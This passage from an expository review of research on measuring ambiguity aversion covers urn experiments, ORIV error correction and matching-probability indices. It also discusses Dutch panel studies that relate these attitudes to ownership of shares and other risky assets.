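Ben Gillen, Erik Snowberg and Leeat Yariv (2019) proposed obviously related instrumental variables (ORIV), a way to recover the true relation from two noisy measurements. Bokern, Linde and colleagues (2023) explain the method and apply it to a large sample in *The Convergent and External Validity of Risk Preference Elicitation Methods*.

In the earlier example, the attitude has a variance of 30 and the error a variance of 70. If each extra unit of the attitude lowers the fraction of wealth in shares by 0.20 points, the covariance between a person's score and their shareholding is −0.20 × 30 = −6. An ordinary regression divides this by the variance of the score, 30 + 70 = 100, and so estimates an effect of −0.06 instead of −0.20.

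With two scores per person, a researcher can instead divide by the covariance between the scores. The errors are unrelated, so only the attitude contributes to the covariance, which is 30. The estimate is then −6/30, or −0.20, which is the true value.

Either score could serve as the main measure, with the other as the instrument that corrects for its error. ORIV combines both arrangements by entering each person in the data twice, with the roles of the scores swapped, and adjusting the standard errors for the duplication. The method also works when both variables contain error, as when researchers compare two ways of measuring an attitude.

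The correction depends on the measurement errors being independent. If a respondent misreads the urn task the same way twice, ORIV treats the misreading as part of the respondent's attitude to ambiguity. ORIV also cannot make up for a small sample. The standard error grows along with the estimate, so a result that was not significant before the correction usually remains insignificant.

### Paying for one random choice

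Some experiments may understate ambiguity aversion because they pay people for one randomly chosen task. Repeating the measurement would not reveal this error, because it would be the same each time.

In *Randomize at your own Risk*, Baillon, Halevy and Li (2021) tested more than 400 people for ambiguity aversion. Bag K held one red chip and one blue chip, and Bag U held two chips of unknown colours. A winning bet paid €10 on Bag K and €10.20 on Bag U, so anyone who chose Bag K gave up 20 cents of potential winnings to avoid ambiguity.

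Suppose a participant makes this choice twice, once for red and once for blue, and a die decides which choice counts. Someone who picks Bag U both times wins if the die selects the colour of the chip that comes out, and the chance of that is 50% whatever is in the bag. Picking Bag U twice therefore gives a 50% chance of €10.20, which is better than the 50% chance of €10 from picking Bag K twice. Because the die removes the ambiguity, an ambiguity-averse person who thinks about the two choices together should pick Bag U both times and will look neutral.

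One group avoided this problem by choosing a colour and then making a single choice of bag, which always counted. In that group, 50% chose Bag K, compared with only 25% to 29% who chose it for both colours in the four groups that made several choices with random payment. Rolling the die before or after the participants chose made no significant difference. Baillon and colleagues conclude that about half of the ambiguity-averse people considered each choice separately and the other half used the die as a hedge.

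Guessing would produce almost the same numbers, since a person who picks at random has a 50% chance of choosing Bag K once and a 25% chance of choosing it twice. Baillon and colleagues reject this explanation because the four possible combinations of answers were far from equally common. About 41% of participants in the two-choice groups picked Bag U both times, while fewer than 10% picked Bag U for red and Bag K for blue.

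This shows that not everyone was guessing, but error could still have contributed, because people in the two-choice groups had to choose Bag K twice to count as averse. Of all the single choices in those groups, 43% were for Bag K, not far below 50%. Counting choices is also flawed, because a person who simply believes that one colour is more likely will choose Bag K for the other colour. The true effect of hedging probably lies between the estimates from counting people and counting choices.

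Random payment had a smaller effect in a follow-up with 215 people, which the pandemic cut short. It reduced the share of ambiguity-averse participants by 11 percentage points, significant only at the 10% level. In this version the experimenters filled Bag U after the random draw, which should make hedging impossible according to some theories.

If people differ in whether they hedge between bets, a score partly measures how they think about experiments, which may have nothing to do with how they invest. The problem is most serious in tasks that include bets on opposite colours. The main question in the American survey always paid out on a purple ball, so respondents had no opposite bet to hedge with.

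### Scales that psychologists use

Psychologists measure intolerance of ambiguity by asking people whether they agree with statements such as "Practically every problem has a solution". This concept is broader than the economic one because it includes a dislike of new, complicated or unsolvable situations, whereas urn tasks measure only how people respond to unknown probabilities. Among university students, paid choice tasks seem to reflect rather different characteristics from these scales. The scales are closer to questions that ask people to describe their own attitude to uncertainty.

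Cavatorta and Schröder (2019), in *Measuring ambiguity preferences*, looked for survey questions that could replace a paid urn task. Participants at Birkbeck College in London answered 46 questions about their attitudes and two hypothetical urn questions, then made real choices between urns. The best single predictor of the real choices was a hypothetical urn question that adjusted the odds step by step. The researchers recommend combining it with four of the attitude statements, or with two if time is short. The combination also predicted choices in a separate sample.

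This supports the French study's use of hypothetical questions, although hypothetical answers predicted little in the Dutch survey. Unlike the Dutch respondents, participants at Birkbeck answered hypothetical and real questions in the same session, which may have encouraged them to be consistent. Cavatorta and Schröder put the paid task last to reduce this effect, and found no sign of it when they reversed the order in two pilot sessions.

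Their benchmark was also a paid urn task, with whatever error such tasks contain. A questionnaire that reproduces the task's results saves money, but its answers do not necessarily predict investments any better.

### Risk attitudes as a benchmark

Economists have measured attitudes to risk for longer than attitudes to ambiguity, using many methods and larger samples. If the risk measures predicted financial behaviour well, the weak results for ambiguity aversion would suggest a problem specific to urn experiments.

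Charness, Garcia and colleagues (2020), in *Do measures of risk attitude in the laboratory predict behavior under risk*, tested five common measures of risk attitude on 1,122 members of a Dutch panel, giving each person only one. Four were choices between gambles, with real payments, and the fifth asked people how willing they were to take risks. Everyone then made three financial decisions within the experiment: dividing €100 among three projects, choosing insurance and choosing a mortgage.

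Most of the measures were related to the investment decision and the mortgage, but only one was related to the insurance choice. The simpler measures did better than the most complicated one. None of the measures was related, even at the 10% significance level, to any of six real outcomes, including savings, the fraction of money in risky investments and self-employment.

Each measure had only about 200 to 250 respondents, enough to detect correlations of about 0.2 reliably but not the smaller ones that matter here. Charness and colleagues also combined the four paid measures into one score for 872 people and found two weak relations, one in the unexpected direction. By their calculation, detecting effects as small as the ones they estimated would take between 1,763 and 142,857 people. The largest number is for self-employment, which contradicts their claim that the lack of a relation there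 is well established because the test had more than 80% power. The study is better evidence that the relations are small than that they are absent.

Bokern and colleagues used a large sample and corrected for measurement error. They had 4,282 Dutch workers, many of them self-employed, complete four kinds of paid risk task and answer four survey questions about their willingness to take risks. Most measures came in two versions, which allowed the researchers to use ORIV to correct for the error. Statistics Netherlands supplied each household's savings, investments and debts from official registers, so those outcomes did not rely on people's memory.

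The correction made the measures agree much better with each other, but only within each type.

| Correlation between | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Two kinds of paid task | 0.20 to 0.45 | 0.30 to 0.88 |
| Two survey questions | 0.35 to 0.62 | 0.53 to 0.94 |
| A paid task and a survey question | 0.07 to 0.26 | 0.11 to 0.39 |

After correction for error, people who scored one standard deviation higher on the survey question about willingness to take financial risks were 11 percentage points more likely to own investments, from a base of 30%. For the paid tasks, the difference was 1 to 2 points and not significant. Each survey question was significantly related to at least six of the seven outcomes, and each paid task to at most three. The correction generally made significant relations larger but did not make insignificant ones significant.

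Part of the survey questions' advantage over urn questions may arise because people base their answers about financial risk-taking on the shares they already own. The answers then describe the behaviour instead of predicting it. Urn questions are less exposed to this problem.

Misunderstanding explains some of the weakness of the paid tasks. Bokern and colleagues repeated the analysis with the 1,114 people who had made no mistakes and rated the instructions as completely clear. In this group, three of the four paid tasks were related to owning investments, with differences of 5 to 10 points, although one was significant only at the 10% level. Results for the other outcomes changed little. These people were probably better educated than the rest, which may also have affected how the tasks worked for them.

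Weak prediction is therefore not unique to ambiguity aversion. The 2.0-point drop in the American survey is at least as large as the differences that Bokern and colleagues found for paid risk tasks in their full sample. However, measures of ambiguity attitude do seem to be noisier than measures of risk attitude. Correlations between answers were lower for ambiguity in the 30 countries, and the Heidelberg students' ambiguity attitudes became less consistent over two months while their risk attitudes did not. In the earlier studies that Duersch and colleagues review, individual measures of risk attitude still had correlations of 0.34 to 0.58 after a year or more.

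Removing the noise from urn scores would probably not be enough for them to predict well. Bokern and colleagues removed much of it from the risk tasks, but most of those tasks were still only weakly related to what people owned. Charness and colleagues suggest that the risks people perceive in real life differ from the exact odds in an experiment. This difference should be larger for ambiguity, because an urn score doesn't measure how unsure a person is about shares. l'Haridon and colleagues recommend replacing urns with naturally uncertain events, for which a newer method seems to give more reliable scores.

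## Measuring attitudes towards real investments

A bet on a share index involves the kind of uncertainty that investors face, but researchers long avoided such bets because people's choices also depend on their beliefs about the index. Suppose someone would rather win €20 if the AEX, the index of large companies on the Amsterdam exchange, rises tomorrow than win €20 if a coin lands heads. They may like ambiguity, or they may think the index has a better than even chance of rising. Bets on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn avoid this problem because nobody has a reason to think one colour more likely than another.

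### How the beliefs cancel

In *Measuring Ambiguity Attitudes for All (Natural) Events*, Baillon, Huang and colleagues (2018) solved this problem without measuring beliefs. Their method divides the future into three events, exactly one of which must happen. For the AEX over the next month, these could be a fall of 4% or more, a change of less than 4%, and a rise of 4% or more. The researcher finds a person's matching probability for each event and for its complement, which is called a composite event because it combines the other two events.

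Someone who gives a large fall a 20% chance must give "no large fall" an 80% chance, and the two chances add up to 100% whatever the person believes. The two matching probabilities also add up to 100% if the person is neutral towards ambiguity, but to less if the person is ambiguity-averse. Dow and Werlang used the same idea in theoretical work in 1992.

Let *S* be a person's average matching probability for the three single events and *C* the average for the three composite events. The two indices are

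*b* = 1 − (*C* + *S*)

*a* = 3 × (⅓ − (*C* − *S*))

Index *b* measures ambiguity aversion and index *a* measures a-insensitivity. An ambiguity-neutral person has an *S* of ⅓ and a *C* of ⅔, so both indices are zero. Someone who treats every event as fifty-fifty has equal *S* and *C*, so *a* is 1.

The table shows two invented investors. Carla expects the index to stay about where it is, and Daan expects a large rise.

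| Event | Carla's belief | Carla's matching probability | Daan's belief | Daan's matching probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large fall | 20% | 29% | 20% | 29% |
| Small change | 60% | 47% | 20% | 29% |
| Large rise | 20% | 29% | 60% | 47% |
| No large fall | 80% | 56% | 80% | 56% |
| Large fall or large rise | 40% | 38% | 80% | 56% |
| No large rise | 80% | 56% | 40% | 38% |

Carla and Daan both have matching probabilities that average 35% for the single events and 50% for the composite ones. For both, *b* is 1 − 0.85 = 0.15, and *a* is 3 × (0.333 − 0.15) = 0.55. From the matching probabilities alone, the researcher finds that they have the same attitudes, even though their forecasts differ.

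This works because both investors' answers follow a straight line, the same one that Dimmock, Kouwenberg and Wakker fitted to their Dutch urn data:

matching probability = *c* + *s* × belief

Here *c* is 0.20 and *s* is 0.45. Beliefs always average ⅓ for the three single events and ⅔ for the composite events, so the line gives averages of *c* + *s*/3 and *c* + 2*s*/3 whatever the beliefs are. Therefore *a* is 1 − *s* and *b* is 1 − *s* − 2*c*. These are the formulas from the Dutch urn survey, so scores for urns and for shares are on the same scale. The line need not fit perfectly, but the indices work less well when one of the three events is very unlikely. *Belief hedges* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2021) later extended the approach to other sets of events for which beliefs cancel out.

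The same line shows how each index affects a decision. For an event that a person believes has a chance *p*,

matching probability = *p* − *b*/2 + *a* × (½ − *p*)

Carla thinks there is an 80% chance of no large fall. Aversion lowers her matching probability for this event by 7.5 percentage points, and insensitivity lowers it by another 16.5. Insensitivity would make no difference for an event she thought had a 50% chance.

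Like an urn score, *b* depends on both perceived ambiguity and attitude. In the alpha-maxmin model it equals (2α − 1) × *a*, so Carla's α is about 0.64. If she learned enough about the index to lower her *a* to 0.20, her *b* would fall to about 0.05 even if her α did not change.

### Four assets and 295 investors

Anantanasuwong and colleagues applied the method in the spring of 2018 to 295 members of a Dutch household panel who owned shares, funds, bonds or options. Each investor answered questions about the AEX, the MSCI World index, Bitcoin and a company they named as familiar. Only 55% could name one, and the others answered about Philips. All events covered one month, and a winning bet paid €15. A large move meant a change of 4% for the two indices, 8% for the company and 30% for Bitcoin.

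| Asset | Average *b* | Average *a* | Average *a* between 0 and 1 | Owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEX | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0 |
| Familiar share | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 89 |
| MSCI World | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 4 |
| Bitcoin | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 7 |

The third column of numbers leaves out impossible or odd answers. For each asset, about a quarter of investors had an *a* above 1, which means they found composite events less attractive on average than the single events they contain. Another 5% to 13% had a negative *a*. Anantanasuwong and colleagues dropped both groups when they interpreted *a* as perceived ambiguity.

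About 58% of the investors were ambiguity-averse towards a given asset, 30% were ambiguity-seeking and 12% were neutral. Investors who were ambiguity-averse towards one asset tended to be ambiguity-averse towards the others, with correlations of 0.62 to 0.74 between assets. The correlations for perceived ambiguity were only 0.35 to 0.55. Anantanasuwong and colleagues conclude that aversion is mostly a single personal trait, while perceived ambiguity depends on both the person and the asset, as the alpha-maxmin and smooth models assume.

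The averages cannot confirm that assumption, though. If α is fixed, a person's *b* should fall in proportion to their *a*. Perceived ambiguity was about 13% lower for the familiar share than for the AEX, so average *b* should have been about 0.02 lower. It was actually 0.01 lower, with a standard error of 0.02, which is equally consistent with a fixed α and a fixed *b*.

The Dutch investors perceived no more ambiguity in the MSCI World index, which covers many countries, than in the AEX, whereas the usual explanation of home bias assumes that foreign shares seem more ambiguous than domestic ones. They were somewhat more averse to ambiguity about the world index (0.21 against 0.17), but the difference was no longer statistically significant when Anantanasuwong and colleagues left out answers with many contradictions. A world index may be a poor stand-in for foreign shares, since its breadth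 could make it seem safer. An earlier experiment by Kilka and Weber (2001) supported the assumption about foreign shares. German students were more ambiguity-averse and more a-insensitive about a foreign share than about a domestic one, although the method did not fully control for attitudes to risk.

### Who owned the assets

Anantanasuwong and colleagues tested whether the two indices predicted ownership of the familiar share, a world index fund and crypto-currency. They left out the AEX because no investor held a fund that tracked it. Ownership of the other three averaged 11% of investors. The table converts the estimates to the change in ownership per standard deviation of each index.

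| Controls | Perceived ambiguity (*a*) | Ambiguity aversion (*b*) |
|---|---|---|
| None except the type of asset | −2.4 points | −1.7 points (10% level) |
| Age, education, income, wealth and similar | −1.8 points | −1.0 points (not significant) |
| Financial literacy and risk attitudes as well | −1.6 points (10% level) | −1.4 points (not significant) |

People who perceived more ambiguity in an asset were less likely to own it. Ambiguity aversion was marginally related to ownership without controls, and not significantly related with controls. But in the last row the two estimates are nearly the same size, and the one for aversion is less precise. When Anantanasuwong and colleagues used a statistical model to remove measurement error from both indices, the estimate for perceived ambiguity roughly tripled, while the estimate for aversion stayed small.

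They also report results for single assets. Investors who perceived more ambiguity were less likely to own a world fund or crypto-currency, and more ambiguity-averse investors were less likely to own crypto-currency. These findings deserve little weight, because only four people owned a world fund and seven owned crypto-currency. With so few owners, the analysis could not include the usual controls, and a different answer from one or two people could change the result. Only the familiar share had a useful number of owners. Perceived ambiguity was related to owning it only at the 10% level, and ambiguity aversion was not related to owning it.

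The same survey went to 230 panel members who owned no such investments. If ambiguity aversion keeps people out of financial markets, these non-investors should have been more averse than the investors. Their average *b* across the four assets was 0.20, compared with 0.18 for investors, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their *a* was higher, at 0.86 compared with 0.79 for investors.

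The Dutch sample is too small to show that ambiguity aversion fails to predict share ownership, although the result looks that way. The difference in *b* could plausibly be anywhere from −0.06 to +0.10. The American urn result implies a gap between shareholders and others of about an eighth of a standard deviation, or roughly 0.05 on this scale. The Dutch comparison can neither confirm nor rule out a gap of that size.

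### Six waves and a model of mistakes

In a larger study, von Gaudecker and colleagues repeated the measurement every six months from November 2018 to May 2021. They questioned the financial decision-makers in households of the LISS panel, which had answered the Dutch urn questions years earlier. The final sample has 2,177 people, of whom 1,702 to 1,991 answered in each wave.

Respondents answered questions about what a €1,000 investment in the AEX would be worth in six months. The questions covered three single events (more than €1,100, less than €950, and anything in between), their three complements, and a value above €1,000. For each event, respondents made three or four choices between winning €20 if the event happened and winning €20 with a known chance, which went up or down depending on their previous answer.

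In each wave, about 55% of people contradicted themselves at least once by valuing an event more highly than a wider event that included it. These contradictions were most common when people thought the two events had been about equally frequent in the past. This suggests they were ordinary mistakes, which are easier to make when the options are close.

Under the plain indices, such mistakes end up in *a*. Von Gaudecker and colleagues instead used a model with an explicit error:

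matching probability = *c* + *s* × belief + error

They required *s* and *c* each to be at least 0 and to sum to at most 1, so that *a* always lies between 0 and 1. For each person, they estimated the beliefs, the two attitudes and the typical size of the error that make the observed choices most likely. They treated any contradiction that no attitude could produce as error. Their aversion score is half of *b*, so the figures below are doubled to match *b*.

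### Stable attitudes, noisy answers

Individual answers changed a great deal between waves. The correlation between people's scores in one of the first three waves and one of the last three was about 0.25 for aversion, 0.36 for *a* and 0.32 for the size of the error. Correcting for measurement error with ORIV, which uses one noisy measurement to correct another, raised these correlations to between 0.95 and 0.99.

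A figure close to 1 means that the lasting part of people's attitudes hardly changed in two and a half years, and that most of the change in measured attitudes was noise. Similarly, students in the Heidelberg experiment may have kept the same underlying attitudes even though their urn choices became less consistent over two months. However, ORIV cannot distinguish a stable attitude from a misunderstanding that a person repeats in every wave.

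In November 2019, the researchers asked similar questions about temperatures in the coming Dutch winter. After correction, aversion carried over completely from shares to weather, with a slope of 1.04. The slope for *a* was 0.60, so someone who finds share prices hard to judge may find the weather easier. The aversion result is better evidence for a general trait of ambiguity aversion than the four-asset study, which covered only financial assets.

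### Four types of people

The effects of the three scores depend on each other. Someone with a very low *a* cannot be strongly averse in this model, and attitudes make little difference to the choices of someone whose answers are mostly error. Von Gaudecker and colleagues therefore pooled each person's data across waves and clustered people into four groups by their scores.

| Type | Share of people | *b* | *a* | Size of error | Chance of preferring an ambiguous bet to an equally likely known one |
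|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near neutral | 30% | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 50% |
| Averse | 27% | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.14 | 15% |
| Seeking | 23% | −0.11 | 0.64 | 0.15 | 64% |
| Noisy | 20% | 0.08 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 45% |

The last column is for an event the person thinks has a 50% chance. Choosing four groups was partly a judgement, since one statistical criterion favoured three groups and another favoured fourteen. With five or eight groups, the researchers found more extreme versions of the same types and mixtures of them.

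The types also differ in education, wealth, age and numerical skills. Of the near-neutral people, 56% had a degree or similar qualification, compared with 33% of the averse. The near-neutral people had average financial assets of about €55,000, compared with €23,000 for the averse. The noisy group was the oldest and did worst on a test of numerical skills.

One person in five in the sample owned risky assets, which here include shares, funds and bonds. The table compares the other types with the near-neutral type. The controls are age, sex, education, income, financial assets, risk aversion and numerical skill.

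| Type | Owns risky assets, no controls | Owns risky assets, with controls | Share invested, no controls | Share invested, with controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averse | −23 points | −8.3 points | −44 points | −17 points |
| Seeking | −9.9 points | −1.6 points (n.s.) | −15 points | −2.6 points (n.s.) |
| Noisy | −18 points | −5.4 points (10% level) | −24 points | −8.5 points (n.s.) |

Here "n.s." means not significant, and estimates without a note are significant at the 1% level. The figures for the share invested come from a Tobit model, which treats people without risky assets as if they wanted a share of zero or less. The 44 points must refer to this notional share, because the average share people actually held was only about 7%, counting non-owners as zero. The signs and the ranking of the types are informative, but no group actually invested 44 points less.

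Adding controls shrinks the gap in share ownership between ambiguity-averse and nearly ambiguity-neutral people by almost two thirds, to 8.3 percentage points, so much of the raw gap reflects differences in wealth, schooling and skill with numbers. The controls may remove too much, since owning shares for years may have made some people wealthier. The adjusted estimate is still safer than the raw one, with a plausible range of about 4 to 13 points.

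The most useful comparison for ambiguity aversion is between the averse and the seeking, because these groups have a similar *a* and make errors of a similar size, but their *b* differs by about 0.41. With controls, the averse were 6.7 percentage points less likely than the seeking to own risky assets (significant at the 1% level). The near-neutral and the seeking differ mainly in *a*, and with controls their ownership was almost the same. In this study, aversion predicts ownership better than a-insensitivity does, the reverse of what Anantanasuwong and colleagues found.

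Anantanasuwong and colleagues mostly asked which investors owned a particular share, while von Gaudecker and colleagues asked who owned any risky assets. The second study had over seven times as many people and measured each up to six times, so its finding on aversion deserves more weight.

The averse and seeking types differ by nearly two standard deviations of the pooled aversion score, so the difference in ownership between them is roughly 3.6 percentage points per standard deviation, compared with 2.0 for the single urn question in the American survey. The comparison is rough because the countries and the definitions of risky assets differ, but the pooled score should have the larger figure if both scores measure the same attitude and the pooled one contains less error.

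Von Gaudecker and colleagues also replaced self-reported assets with administrative records matched to each person. The averse type again differed from the near-neutral and seeking types, with and without controls. This is a partial exception to the lack of studies that combine official wealth data with measured ambiguity attitudes. The noisy group was closer to the seeking group in the official data than in the self-reports, perhaps because people who answer erratically also forget to report some of their assets.

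### Are real assets better than urns?

Anantanasuwong and colleagues argue that real assets produce more reliable scores than urns. In their data, 69% of the variation in *b* was common to all four assets, whereas repeated urn measures correlated at 0.15 to 0.30. Personal characteristics explained 23% of the variation, compared with at most 3% for urns. When they scored each of the three pairs of events separately, 60% of the variation was still common, so averaging over the pairs does not fully explain the improvement.

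Some of this may reflect how people fill in questionnaires. Most of the 23% came from financial literacy and, above all, risk aversion, which the same survey measured with similar lists of choices. A person who picks the right-hand option in every row gets the highest possible *b* and also looks extremely risk-averse. About one investor in ten made this kind of mistake, in one direction or the other, on nearly every list for a given asset. Removing answers with three or more such mistakes per asset lowered the average *b* from 0.18 to 0.13 and the explained variation from 23% to 18%, but hardly changed the common variation.

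A more serious problem is that people answered about all four assets in one sitting. Von Gaudecker and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.6 between aversion towards shares and aversion towards winter temperatures when people answered both sets of questions in the same session. The correlation between aversion towards shares in one wave and the same measure in a later wave was only 0.25. Share prices and the weather have little in common, so part of the similarity within a session must come from something temporary, such as mood or how people happened to read the questions that day.

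Dividing the raw correlation of 0.25 by the corrected one of 0.95 gives a reliability of about 0.26 for one wave, no higher than that of many urn tasks. By the Spearman-Brown formula, averaging six waves would raise it to about 0.68. The gain in that study therefore seems to come mostly from asking the same people repeatedly, which researchers could also do with urns. A fair comparison would require giving the same people both tasks on at least two dates.

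Urn experiments give a reasonable idea of how averse investors are to ambiguity on average, but they understate how unsure investors are about actual investments. Anantanasuwong and colleagues compared their investors with the 126 investors in the Dutch urn survey of Dimmock and colleagues. Average aversion was similar, at 0.14 for urns and 0.18 for real assets, but perceived ambiguity was 0.35 for urns and 0.64 to 0.75 for the assets.

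### What index a measures

Economists interpret *a* as the width of the range of probabilities a person considers, as a limited ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones, or as the result of careless answers. The interpretation matters because only a person who perceives too much ambiguity would clearly benefit from more information about shares.

The case that *a* reflects perceived ambiguity rests on how it changes with what people know. Investors who named a familiar company perceived about 0.14 less ambiguity in its shares than in the AEX. For those who answered about Philips by default, the difference was about 0.05. Non-investors, only 18% of whom could name a company, hardly distinguished between the four assets. The Rotterdam finance students who received price information on newly listed shares became less a-insensitive. A general weakness with probabilities cannot explain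 why the same person has a lower *a* for a company they know.

Other evidence points to cognition. In the first version of their paper, Baillon, Huang and colleagues (2016) had 104 students bet on how the AEX would move during the roughly 25-minute experiment. Some had only 25 seconds for each list of choices. Their average *a* was 0.34, compared with 0.15 for students without a time limit, while *b* did not change. Both groups had the same information about the index, so the time limit must have changed how the students thought. This does not rule out perception, because someone in a hurry may really consider a wider range of odds, and Baillon and colleagues describe the result both ways.

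Among the Dutch investors, *a* was lower for people with more education and financial literacy, and higher for people who responded too little to differences in known odds, such as those of a die. Known odds involve no ambiguity, so *a* must partly measure a more general difficulty with probabilities.

Careless answers push *a* towards 1. A person who ticks the same row in every list gives single and composite events the same matching probability, which makes *a* exactly 1, as if they perceived complete ambiguity. The 30 Dutch investors who finished the survey module in under ten minutes had an average *a* of 0.98. Error accounted for 75% of the variation in *a* when Anantanasuwong and colleagues kept all the answers, and 47% when they kept only values between 0 and 1. Error accounted for 25% of the variation in *b*. Keeping only values of *a* between 0 and 1 removes a third of them but still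 includes everyone who ticked the same row throughout.

The model with explicit errors deals with this better. Using the plain indices, von Gaudecker and colleagues found a median *a* of 0.82, and people who made larger errors tended to have a higher *a*. With their model, the median fell to 0.60 and *a* was no longer related to the size of people's errors. Mistakes therefore inflate *a* considerably, but most people would still be a-insensitive without them.

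Because *a* mixes all three, its relation with ownership is hard to interpret. In the four-asset study, the estimate fell by about a third when education, financial literacy and risk attitudes were added as controls, as one would expect if *a* partly reflects skill with money and numbers. Anantanasuwong and colleagues tentatively suggest that reducing perceived ambiguity would encourage share ownership more than trying to change people's aversion to it. They propose testing this by giving some people financial training and recording their later investments.

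### Owning shares may change the answers

Questions about shares are more vulnerable to reverse causality than questions about urns. An investor who buys shares in a company starts reading about it, which may narrow the range of outcomes they consider plausible. Some people probably named a company as familiar because they already owned its shares. Low perceived ambiguity could therefore result from ownership, and a survey taken on one date cannot separate this from the effect of perceived ambiguity on ownership that theory predicts.

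Market events affect the answers. In May 2020, shortly after the pandemic made share prices swing wildly, aversion, *a* and the size of errors were all above their trend in the six-wave study. The changes were small and mostly temporary, which suggests that ordinary price movements have little lasting effect on people's attitudes. Years of owning shares could have a larger effect, for example by making people better with numbers and more at ease with questions about an index.

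Ambiguity aversion is less exposed to this problem than perceived ambiguity, since it carried over completely to questions about the weather. However, the four types are based only on answers about the AEX. Using scores based on winter temperatures would be a stronger test, because temperatures are a real source of uncertainty that has little to do with anyone's portfolio. Another would be to check whether, among people who owned no risky assets in the early waves, those less averse to ambiguity were more likely to buy some later.
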